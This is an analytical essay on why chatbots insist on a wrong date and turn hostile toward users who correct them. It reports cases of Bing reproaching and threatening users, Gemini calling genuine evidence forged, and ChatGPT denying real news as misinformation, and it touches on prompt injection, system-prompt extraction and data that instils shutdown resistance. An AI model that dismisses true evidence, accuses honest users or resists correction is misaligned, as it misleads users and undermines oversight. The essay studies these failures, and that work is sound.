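Nobody has measured these probabilities in a real date dispute, and models don't reliably follow Bayes' theorem. Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to judge a model's response, not to describe how models work. Models clearly depart from it in how they respond to repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting tables of facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred a table from a government or newspaper to one from an individual or a social media account. But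 when the researchers showed the same social media table twice, under the same account name, the models preferred it to the government's.

A second copy of a claim from the same source should not change a model's answer. If repetition worked in date disputes as it did with the invented subjects, persistent users would persuade the chatbot, but in several published cases they did not. One difference is that the models had no stored knowledge about the invented subjects, so the repeated claim only had to outweigh another document.

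### The argument from missing traces

In the transcript from In That Howling Infinite, ChatGPT denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, arguing that so large an event would have left traces everywhere. This is an argument from silence, which treats the lack of a record as evidence that something did not happen. Such arguments are often sound. Someone who reads today's news and finds nothing about a president's capture has good reason to doubt it, because the news would almost certainly have reported it.

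For a model without search, the argument depends on when the event happened. If the event is dated after the training cutoff, the training data will contain no reports of it whether or not it happened, so their absence shouldn't change the model's belief. ChatGPT had not objected to the 2026 dates in the conversation, so it could have worked out that its training data might well stop before the capture.

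The mistake is worse for bigger events. A newspaper reader who finds no report of a supposed event should doubt it more the bigger it is, since more people would have reported it. A model that applies this reasoning to its training data will be most confident in denying the most important news, even though the data contains no reports of any event after the cutoff, whatever its size.

For events shortly before the cutoff, the argument has only limited force, because training data on the last few months is thin. To conclude that it would have heard of something, a model would also need to know where its knowledge ends, and many don't. Qian and colleagues found that two Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70 per cent of the financial figures in their test. When asked to choose the right figure, they were correct 36 or 37 per cent of the time, not far above the 27 per cent expected from guessing.

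The argument would have been sound if ChatGPT had searched current news and found nothing. Instead, it treated the lack of reports in its own memory as evidence against the capture and did not accept the reports the blogger supplied.

### Does training against misinformation make models suspicious?

ChatGPT and Perplexity both mentioned misinformation when they denied Maduro's capture, which suggests that training may be part of the cause. Developers want their models to challenge conspiracy theories, correct false premises and resist manipulation. If most of the startling claims in such training are false, a model might learn to treat startling claims as false in general. But the wording of the replies alone is weak evidence for this, because a model could have picked up the same phrases from the many articles about fake news on the web.

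The closest experiment used instructions instead of training. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as American adults and rate how believable they found claims about events after October 2023, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some first received a briefing on persuasion techniques common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority.

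The briefing made Gemini 2.5 Flash more suspicious of true claims. Its average rating for them fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating for false claims did not fall. When the briefing included a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false, Gemini separated true claims from false ones better than it had with no briefing. GPT-4o-mini improved even without the reminder. Guo and colleagues also tried the briefings on 749 people, whose belief in true claims hardly changed.

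So teaching a model about manipulation can make it doubt true news, but the effect depends on the model and on how the lesson is presented. The effect was also fairly small, a drop of less than half a point on a seven-point scale, which is much milder than calling a BBC report a forgery.

Training a model not to give in to users could have a similar side effect. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models changed their answers when a user or a trustworthy source suggested a different one. Half of the suggested changes were corrections. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, so it looked much less sycophantic. But it also adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27 per cent of the time, against 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. System prompts that warned models against sycophancy reduced both kinds of change.

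The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside two small open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models gave in less often, and their scores on general tests stayed about the same, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. This suggests that a developer who trains against sycophancy without also rewarding the acceptance of good corrections could get a model that resists those corrections too.

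Other findings count against a simple version of the hypothesis. Fouilhé and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found no consistent shift towards stored knowledge. Post-training reduced the share of answers from memory by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 points in the Instruct versions of Mistral's Ministral-3. Google DeepMind's experiment showed that Gemini's doubt about dates could pass from one model to another through sample answers, but did not identify its original cause.

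Researchers could test the misinformation hypothesis directly by training two copies of the same model, one with material on misinformation and one without, and showing both true news from after their cutoff. No one appears to have published such a test. For Gemini 3, there is more evidence for Alice Blair's guess that training on artificial tests caused the suspicion, since *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* and *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* both quote reasoning traces about tests and simulations. The misinformation hypothesis fits ChatGPT's replies better, but it remains a guess without reasoning traces from those conversations.

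### When doubt is justified

Some users do lie about dates and events, and others pass on false stories that they believe. A model that accepts these stories can do harm. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how models handle Chinese misinformation, gives the example of a claim that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed twelve people over a land dispute. A model replied that this was not a rumour, cited a police report and said that the local government had confirmed the twelve deaths. The police had investigated and found no such case, so the model had made up the official confirmation.

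A cautious model will sometimes doubt a claim that turns out to be true, and this is not necessarily a mistake. Shapira and colleagues argue for judging a model by the evidence it had at the time, because an unsupported claim can be true and good evidence can mislead. By this standard, ChatGPT could reasonably withhold judgment at first, but it never had grounds for stating that the capture had not happened.

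Maduro's capture also shows that an event can be real even when a picture of it is fake. According to Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026), fake pictures of the captured president circulated as the news broke. A chatbot could have correctly called one of those pictures a forgery and still been wrong to conclude that Maduro remained in power, since people also make fakes of major events that really happen.

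## Why a model sticks to an answer it has already given

Each time the user sends a message, the app gives the model the conversation so far, and the model writes a reply that is likely to come next. By the time the user offers a correction, that conversation usually includes the model's own earlier answer. If that answer firmly stated that the year is 2024, a reply that agrees with it is more likely than one that contradicts it, presumably because people in the training text mostly stood by what they had just said.

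In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured this effect by giving 22 open models pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as though the model had given it, "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and compared the answers to the second question. The first answer shifted the second, although nobody had asked the model to be consistent. The effect depended on one direction in the model's internal numbers, much as verb tense did in the work of van Adrichem and colleagues. Erasing that direction removed at least 83 per cent of the effect in every model. For some pairs of questions, however, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely.

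Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations with four models. When a model could see its earlier replies in full, mistakes and invented facts in them could spread to later replies. Cutting the earlier replies to one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often left the quality of later replies unchanged.

### Hiding a model's own answer

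The most direct test of whether models favour their own answers comes from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, July 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and University College London. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities. A second message then gave Gemma advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, and invited Gemma to change its answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or say nothing. Gemma could see its own first answer in half the runs, and the researchers replaced that answer with "xx" in the rest.

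Gemma changed its first answer 32.5 per cent of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the adviser gave no advice, Gemma never changed it. Showing Gemma the answer made it more likely to give that answer, by about 21 percentage points on average, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

| Test | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer visible |
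|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, invented cities | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, first answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, all advice | 42.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o, no advice | 35.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o, opposing advice only | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The researchers then tested three explanations. The first was that Gemma might just be copying the visible answer without rereading the question. To check, they asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and presented the wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5 per cent of the time, so it was not just copying. The second was that text in the context outweighs stored knowledge. But the bias was about as strong with invented cities, which Gemma had no stored knowledge of and whose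 latitudes were all in the prompt.

In the third test, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 31.3 per cent of the time when it was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible, a difference small enough to be chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency and applies only to answers a model takes to be its own. The evidence for this is good, but the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and that alone might have made Gemma discount the answer. In any case, every earlier reply in an ordinary chat appears as the model's own.

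### The opposite error

In the same experiment, Gemma gave too much weight to opposing advice. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' theorem would justify. Supporting advice had roughly the right effect.

Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 4 to 1 to

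4 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.7 to 1,

or about 63 per cent, so it should keep its answer. With an adviser of that accuracy, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence had been above about 96 per cent. Even an adviser who was right half the time, and so no better than a coin toss, usually changed Gemma's answer if its confidence was below 77 per cent.

Seeing its own answer counteracted a model's overreaction to opposing advice, but which effect was stronger depended on the model. With their answers in view, Gemma ended up slightly too confident after opposing advice, while GPT-4o ended up much too unsure and switched 83.8 per cent of the time. The own-answer bias therefore doesn't make a chatbot stubborn by itself, since GPT-4o's bias was strong when nobody objected but did very little to stop it switching when somebody did.

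Other research also finds that models more often err by giving way or not objecting at all. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements into requests for reading and study material in five languages. Seven models objected in only 65.3 per cent of their replies, and even when they objected, they often also praised or confirmed the false statement. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) found that eight models left errors uncorrected in 19 to 90 per cent of routine tasks, even though they could recognise them.

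A challenge that offers no evidence can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and challenged their answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models switched away from correct answers while others strongly resisted, and their accuracy before the challenge did not fully explain the difference. Resistance helps when the first answer is right, but it might also make a model hard to correct when it is wrong about the year. A mathematics test can't show whether it does, because a model can redo a calculation to check it but can't check the date that way.

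A chatbot that holds out through a long argument is therefore unusual, and something must be restraining its normal tendency to give in.

### Confidence and new evidence

A model may stick to its first answer because it was confident in it. Confidence here means the probability a model gives its answer, which can differ from how firmly it words that answer. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemma's confidence predicted very well whether it would switch, and its resistance to switching rose abruptly above a threshold. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asked models to rate their own confidence while a persuader tried to change their answers, and those that started with lower ratings were more likely to switch. When a model did switch, its rating had usually been falling for several rounds.

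These studies measured confidence but did not manipulate it, so they show that confidence predicts resistance, not that it causes it. Something else about a question may produce both high confidence and a firm answer. If confidence does matter, a model that is 98 per cent sure of its year, as in the invented example in the previous section, would be above even the highest of Gemma's thresholds.

There is better evidence that a challenge works less well when it brings no new information. Kumaran and colleagues varied the adviser's stated accuracy and found that Gemma changed its answer more often when that accuracy was higher. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) varied what a user said about errors planted in a reply. Gemini 3 Flash dealt with the error 81.7 per cent of the time without feedback, 84.9 per cent after a bare "Wrong", and 90.9 per cent when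 the user said what the problem was. Missing evidence can't be the main cause of every date dispute, though, because in two of them the model dismissed evidence the user had supplied. Andrej Karpathy gave Gemini 3 articles and pictures, and the blogger who argued with ChatGPT about Maduro pasted in whole news reports.

### How much the model matters

Models can respond to the same challenge in opposite ways. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 short mathematics problems, roughly half of which lacked the information needed to solve them. They challenged each answer in three ways: by asking "Are you sure?", by asking the same question with the model's answer repeated in it, and by suggesting that the answer should be 36, which was almost always wrong.

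The unsolvable problems more closely resemble a date dispute. A model with no clock and no date in its input should say it can't tell the date, just as it should say it can't solve a problem with a missing number. GPT-4o gave an unsuitable answer to 59 per cent of these problems and, when challenged, kept 73 to 77 per cent of those answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 kept 77 to 92 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept fewer than half, but when the user suggested 36, it often switched to another wrong answer instead of saying that the problem had no solution. A DeepSeek model corrected about half its errors on these problems, but it dropped 31 to 43 per cent of its correct answers on the solvable ones.

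GPT-4o appears to stick to its answers in the study by Lachenmaier and colleagues but to change them readily in the DeepMind experiment. The most likely reason is that the studies challenged its answers differently. In the DeepMind experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave it a specific alternative from an adviser with a stated accuracy, while Lachenmaier and colleagues offered only doubt or a poor guess.

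Training can also make a model almost impossible to correct. *Resist and Update* (2026) fine-tuned a model only to withstand pressure. The model then resisted every new form of pressure in the test, but it changed its answer in only 1 per cent of the cases where it should have. This result is more extreme than the side effects that Shapira and colleagues found, and the training was deliberately one-sided. No one outside the companies knows whether anything similar happened to the chatbots in the published disputes.

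### Short replies

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model can abandon a right answer or correct a wrong one. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that the length of the model's reply affects how often it corrects wrong answers far more than how often it abandons right ones. Lee tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. After each answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model then wrote a reply and gave its final answer. In the main comparison, Lee limited the reply to either 96 or 1,024 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The shorter limit allows a few sentences.

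| Model and questions | Wrong answers corrected, short → long limit | Right answers abandoned, short → long limit | Change in accuracy after the challenge, short → long limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 12.3% → 43.2% | 8.4% → 13.6% | −1.3 → +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 21.8% → 43.1% | 13.0% → 12.6% | −2.6 → +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 21.3% → 49.6% | 3.6% → 3.6% | −0.1 → +3.9 points |
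| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU (short limit of 256 tokens) | 27.3% → 33.7% | 16.9% → 19.7% | +1.2 → +2.2 points |

Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If *a* is the share of right answers, *c* the share of wrong ones that the model corrects and *k* the share of right ones that it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*.

The challenge therefore helps when *a* is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, that threshold is 76 per cent, and the model's starting accuracy was 66 per cent.

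Lee also looked inside the models. With short replies, the signal that separated the wrong answers a model would correct from those it would keep also helped predict which right answers it would abandon. The models seemed to have a single tendency to change their answers, whether right or wrong. With long replies, this overlap disappeared. A single tendency is a problem because preventing bad changes can also prevent good ones. In a test on answers given without any reasoning, an adjustment to Qwen3-4B's internal numbers stopped the model from abandoning right answers but also cut its corrections from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent.

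Lee set the limits and kept the questions the same, so the experiment shows that cutting replies short causes these small models to correct fewer errors. It doesn't show that a chatbot sticks to its errors for the same reason when it answers in one sentence without being cut off, since the limit often stopped a model halfway through its reasoning. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B failed to correct more than half of its wrong MMLU answers.

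### Commitment and repetition

In the third large experiment, *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) showed 18 models 24 frames from a short video and asked questions such as which object the user had in mind. They gave the models two to seven true clues to each answer. The models did much worse when the clues came one per message than when they came together, even though every frame stayed in view. They tended to guess after the first clue and then build on that guess.

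Deleting a model's earlier replies before it gave its last answer improved accuracy in all six models the team tested this way, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Planting a wrong guess in those replies lowered accuracy by 2.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 28.9 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The earlier replies also made models rely less on the evidence. When the clues came together, blanking out the frames that showed the relevant events lowered accuracy by 15 points more than blanking out other frames. When the clues were spread over several messages, the difference was 5.7 points, and deleting the earlier replies raised it to 13.7.

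Planting a wrong answer did more harm than planting a wrong observation. In one test, GPT-4.1 got 55.3 per cent of the questions right when the planted replies misdescribed the video but promised to wait before answering, and 44.0 per cent when they named a wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 50.7 to 19.3 per cent. This supports part of the idea that a confident first answer causes stubbornness, namely that committing to an answer matters, whatever probability the model gave it.

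Repeating a wrong answer seems to make a model less likely to drop it. After stating a wrong answer once, models dropped it in their next reply 61.5 per cent of the time. This fell to 44.4 per cent after two replies in a row, 32.9 after three, and 23.5 after four or more. But models are more likely to repeat a wrong answer when the question is hard, which would produce the same pattern even if repetition had no effect, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. Their planted guesses show that wrong earlier replies do harm, but not that each further repetition adds to it.

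Telling the models that they were wrong sometimes helped little. In a smaller test, the user named the model's wrong answer, said it was incorrect and asked for a revision using all the clues. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 46.7 to 49.3 per cent, a gain that could be due to chance. InternVL3.5-8B's rose from 28.7 to 40.0 per cent. LLaVA-Video-7B's rose only from 15 to 16 per cent, but it reached 37 per cent when the researchers hid the model's earlier replies and offered no correction. An instruction to ignore earlier answers did not help Qwen3-VL-8B.

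The strongest models were less likely to repeat an answer they had just given after a new clue ruled it out. Open models did so 29 to 65 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 29.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 14.7 per cent. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral judgments, found that more capable models held out longest against people who disagreed with them. Both findings could hold if good models respond to evidence, such as a clue, but resist a crowd's disagreement, which is mostly pressure.

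### Bing's year and the letters in "seventeen"

The own-answer bias can only explain what a model does after it has answered. It can't explain ChatGPT's first denial of Maduro's capture, or the doubts in Gemini's reasoning traces before it replied. It may have contributed to Bing's *Avatar* argument and the exchange in the "seventeen" video, where the model had already given an answer.

Bing's reversal is harder to explain. Bing had already given both the correct date and the false claim about the film when the user pointed out that they clashed, so a preference for its own answers would have favoured both. Armstrong's experiment suggests that, having said the film was not out, Bing was more likely to give a year in which that would be true. But the same effect could have led Bing to drop the claim about the film, because it had also given the correct year. Overreaction to criticism would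 also have favoured the correct year, since the user was disputing the claim about the film. None of these studies predicts which of two contradictory answers a model will keep, so the reversal remains unexplained. The studies fit Bing's later behaviour better. Once it had said that the year was 2022, it repeated the claim, and the user could offer little evidence against it except the date on a phone.

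In the "seventeen" video, ChatGPT had named a number and repeated it several times. The user's objections gave it no new information beyond the spelling it had already given. Its replies were also brief, and Lee's results suggest that such replies leave little room for a recount, although nobody has run that experiment on OpenAI's voice model. The bias is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Gemma usually dropped a wrong answer when it could easily get the question right. ChatGPT's difficulty with counting letters probably mattered too.

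OpenAI could separate the two causes by giving the voice model the spelled-out word many times, keeping its earlier answer of "three" in the conversation for half the trials and removing it for the other half. If the model answered "three" equally often in both halves, the error would come from its counting. If it found the fourth e more often without the earlier answer, that answer would have been contributing to the error.

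## Why disagreement turns into accusation

A model can stick to a wrong answer without criticizing the person who corrects it. ChatGPT's voice mode miscounted the letters in "seventeen" and repeated its count through about five corrections without blaming Husk. In most of the other disputes, the model found fault with someone, and Bing, Gemini and ChatGPT each did so differently.

### Reproach, forgery and diagnosis

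Bing's complaint was moral. In its last three replies in the *Avatar* transcript, as Willison reproduces them, Bing calls the user "wrong, confused, and rude" and itself "right, clear, and polite", and never mentions the date. In all three, it repeats that the user has not been a good user and that Bing has been a good chatbot.

Gemini 3 accused Andrej Karpathy of using AI to fake his evidence and fool it. Digital Watch reports that it also accused him of gaslighting. ChatGPT, by contrast, usually treated the user as an honest person who had been misled by headlines or forgers, and explained how the confusion had come about.

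A user accused of forgery can, at least in principle, respond with better evidence, and search results did clear Karpathy. Evidence doesn't help a user accused of bad manners, which is why Bing could tell its user that nothing would help. A diagnosis is the mildest of the three accusations, but it can still sting. Wired, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, called Perplexity's reply about Venezuela "scolding", although the reply contains no harsh words.

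One conversation can include more than one kind of blame, as Bing's did when it moved from diagnosis to reproach.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation is that the model infers the accusation. If it treats a user's claim as false, the remaining explanations for why the user keeps making it are that the user is mistaken, joking or lying, or has a faulty phone.

One explanation is that language models continue a conversation by writing a likely next turn, and the next turn of a quarrel is often sharper than the last. Once the model has written one hostile reply, another becomes more likely.

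The cause could also be the assistant's character. Post-training or the system prompt may give it a persona that expresses feelings, so it sounds hurt when it disagrees. Or the developer may have trained the model to resist manipulation and misinformation, and it responds to an honest user with suspicion.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | With a polite user | Once the model accepts the fact | In a model with a plain manner |
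|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Blame appears anyway and grows with the evidence | Blame stops | Blame appears, calmly worded |
| Continuation | Blame starts mild and builds on the model's own replies | Hostility lingers | Hostility can still build |
| Character | Blame appears anyway, as hurt | Hurt can outlast the dispute, and appears where no fact is at issue | No reproach |
| Trained suspicion | Blame can appear in the first reply | Blame stops | Blame appears, in words like "fake" and "misinformation" |

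### Explaining the user

A chatbot can infer from good evidence that it has grounds to accuse the user. Suppose, for example, that among people who give a chatbot the wrong year, 20 are honestly mistaken for every one who is playing a trick. A model that treats the user's year as certainly wrong should put the chance of a trick at about 5 per cent.

The user then pastes in a news article bearing the disputed date. Someone who was merely mistaken could hardly ever produce one, say 1 time in 500, whereas a trickster could do it half the time. The odds of a mistake against a trick become

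20 × 0.002 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08 to 1,

and the chance of a trick rises to about 93 per cent. The article should have made the model doubt its own date. Because the model has ruled that out, the article counts against the user's honesty instead.

ChatGPT's argument with the blogger about Nicolás Maduro roughly followed this pattern. As the blogger's evidence improved, ChatGPT suggested increasingly elaborate deceptions to explain it.

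Gemini looks for explanations even when nobody is arguing with it. Jeff Kaufman asked it for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, and the reasoning trace he published in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* includes several possible explanations: a wrongly set system clock, a request for predictions, and "a future model with future data", which is close to the truth. Gemini had no user to accuse, so it attributed the conflict over the date to its own situation.

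Gemini 3 may be especially prone to filling such gaps. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer in 88 per cent of such cases, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. A model that often guesses at facts may also guess at a user's motives, though the test did not measure that.

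The end of Karpathy's dispute fits the inference explanation well. Once Gemini had searched and accepted the year, it no longer had to explain why he disagreed with it, and it apologised. ChatGPT's behaviour fits less well, because it conceded that Maduro was in custody but never withdrew what it had said about the BBC and Associated Press reports.

Inference does not have to end in an accusation, however. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the user's claim to be writing from the future let Gemini explain the evidence without blaming anyone. The voice model in the "seventeen" dispute did not explain why Husk persisted. Inference also does not determine the tone, since a model could conclude that a user was lying and say so in one dry sentence, without demanding an apology.

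### Whether hostility feeds on itself

In the *Avatar* argument, the user was not hostile first, so Microsoft's remark that Bing reflected the tone of its users explains little here. If anything in the conversation made Bing more hostile, it was mostly Bing's own earlier replies. The transcript gives some support for this, since Bing's complaints grew sharper and it reused whole sentences from one reply to the next. It also repeated itself in another conversation Willison reproduces, about its inability to remember past sessions, where it wrote one sentence after another beginning "I feel scared because".

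Abe Gurko's tone can explain at most part of how ChatGPT treated him in their argument about the mayor of New York. ChatGPT called him confused before he swore at it, so his rudeness can't have caused that remark. Its curt "Do whatever you want" came afterwards and may well have been a response to his tone. Continuation can't explain the answers to Wired's question about Venezuela, because ChatGPT and Perplexity blamed misinformation in their first replies, before there was any quarrel to continue. Karpathy doesn't quote his own messages, so his tone is unknown.

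No published experiment seems to have measured a model's tone in a dispute about the date. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) comes closest. It gave nine models a task and then repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Most of the tasks were number puzzles with no solution, but some were questions of opinion or fact, such as the capital of France. The rejections were usually neutral, but in one set of conversations they were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Another model scored each reply for frustration, from 0 to 10.

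In conversations with seven rejections, the average score of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 in the first reply to 5.5 in the eighth. More than 70 per cent of these conversations reached 5 or more, compared with under 1 per cent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Repeated rejection can therefore worsen a model's tone, but most models stayed calm under the same treatment.

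Gemma and Gemini also mostly blamed themselves. Gemma wrote of struggling and giving up, and Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. The reply closest to Bing's ultimatum came from Gemini Flash, which announced that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Being told it is wrong does not by itself determine whom a model blames. The models probably differ because Gemma really had failed to solve the puzzles, whereas a model in a date dispute treats its answer as correct.

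Soligo and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma to stay calm, using 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies to number puzzles. This cut its share of highly frustrated replies from 35 to 0.3 per cent. But when they gave this version the beginning of a very distressed reply to finish, it stayed highly frustrated 38 per cent of the time. None of the models tested this way recovered consistently. Distressed text in the context can evidently make even a calm model write more of it, though the effect is stronger when the model is finishing a half-written outburst than when it is answering a new message from the user.

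Two other studies suggest that the pull weakens between replies. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues tracked how far three open models moved from their usual assistant persona in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. They measured this along one direction in each model's internal numbers, with traits such as calm and methodical towards one end and flippant and bitter towards the other. The user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on its previous position.

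If this held in date disputes, a polite user should keep bringing the model back to its normal manner, but Bing's user did not manage that. However, the conversations studied covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, not disputed facts. Messages that pressed the models to reflect on themselves were among those that moved them away from their usual persona. "Why do you sound aggressive?" is arguably one, but Bing had already complained about its time being wasted before the user asked that.

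*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that GPT and DeepSeek models instructed to be sarcastic became less adversarial over many turns and drifted back towards their default style, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed less. Models instructed to be cold grew warmer. The sarcasm came from an instruction rather than a quarrel, but the result shows that a harsh tone does not necessarily intensify as a conversation continues. Whether it fades or grows may depend on the model's default style.

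### A persona with feelings

Bing's manner was unusually emotional. Its leaked system prompt included instructions to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging" and to identify as "Bing Search", not as an assistant. Willison suspected that the instruction to be entertaining caused the emotional replies. He also guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its replies, because ChatGPT had produced nothing comparable in over two months. However, the leaked text contains no instruction to take offence, and doing so is at odds with being "positive".

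Bing expressed hurt and hostility even in conversations where no one disputed the date, as the character explanation predicts. Marvin von Hagen, a student who had got Bing to reveal its prompt, asked for its honest opinion of him. Bing called him a potential threat to its "integrity and safety" and said it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* quotes Bing telling another user "I don't care if you are dead or alive". In the conversation about its memory, Bing said it was sad and scared. In the second conversation that Business Today described, Bing had the date right but still blamed the user.

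A chatbot can accuse a user without having an emotional persona. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes an early reviewer who described the model's personality as "terse and direct", yet Gemini 3 accused Karpathy of forgery. ChatGPT's long replies about Maduro read like source criticism. A persona with feelings explains Bing's reproaches much better than it explains the suspicion all three chatbots showed.

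An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that disagreement and harshness can occur separately. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and used the stories to find a direction in the model's internal numbers for each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened some of these directions while Claude answered users who made very unlikely claims.

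One user believed their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagreed politely, suggested confirmation bias and proposed testing the claim with a sealed, dated painting. With "calm" strongly weakened, it still blamed confirmation bias, but it also swore, demanded proof in capital letters and told the user, "You're having a mental breakdown." With "loving" strengthened, it called the paintings a "profound gift".

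Across the test, strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Strengthening "angry", "afraid" or "desperate" also made it harsher. The experiment changed the model's internal numbers directly, so it shows that these emotion directions can change a model's tone, but not that they caused the change in Bing's. The users in the test were also wrong, while those in the date disputes were right, although a model that assigns a high probability to the wrong year would respond to both in much the same way.

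Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood inside Claude. The emotion directions followed the passage the model was reading or about to write, and the model could retrieve earlier emotions from previous parts of the conversation. This is a plausible mechanism for continuation, because a model without a lasting mood could still stay hostile while its hostile replies remain in the context.

Post-training affects how strongly a model tends towards such a tone, whether or not the developer intends it to. In Claude, it reduced the activity of directions such as "spiteful" and "obstinate" and increased that of "brooding" and "gloomy". The researchers think this may reflect training against both flattery and "defensive hostility". Soligo and colleagues found that the base versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress, but post-training increased it in Gemma and reduced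 it in the other two. From a neutral opening, 6 per cent of post-trained Gemma's continuations expressed high frustration, compared with 2 per cent for its base version and none for post-trained Qwen or OLMo.

### The language of suspicion

One would expect models trained to resist deception to accuse users of forgery and talk of misinformation. Bing's prompt included a warning about users who might try to manipulate it, "such as testing, acting", and Bing described von Hagen's method of extracting the prompt as a cyberattack. Bing had some reason to suspect von Hagen, who had posed as an OpenAI developer, but it had no reason to accuse the polite *Avatar* user of trying to deceive it.

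A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* wondered whether Gemini's doubts were a side effect of defences against prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. These attacks often try to convince the model of something strange about its situation, so a model trained to resist them might also distrust a surprising but correct date. This is only a guess, but it is consistent with traces in which the model was suspicious even though no user was arguing with it.

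The first replies to Wired also fit trained suspicion, because ChatGPT and Perplexity brought up misinformation before anyone had disagreed with them. But trained suspicion and inference predict mostly the same behavior, and the published cases don't distinguish between them. Trained suspicion also doesn't explain Bing's complaints about rudeness, which are not about deception.

Reading a company's training data might not show why its chatbot accuses users. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small sets of ordinary-looking sample conversations that gave models unwanted habits, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read the datasets predicted their effects correctly 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An accusatory manner could likewise come from examples that contain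 no accusations, and a developer might discover it only by disagreeing with the trained model.

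## Dates in prompts, web search and training as remedies

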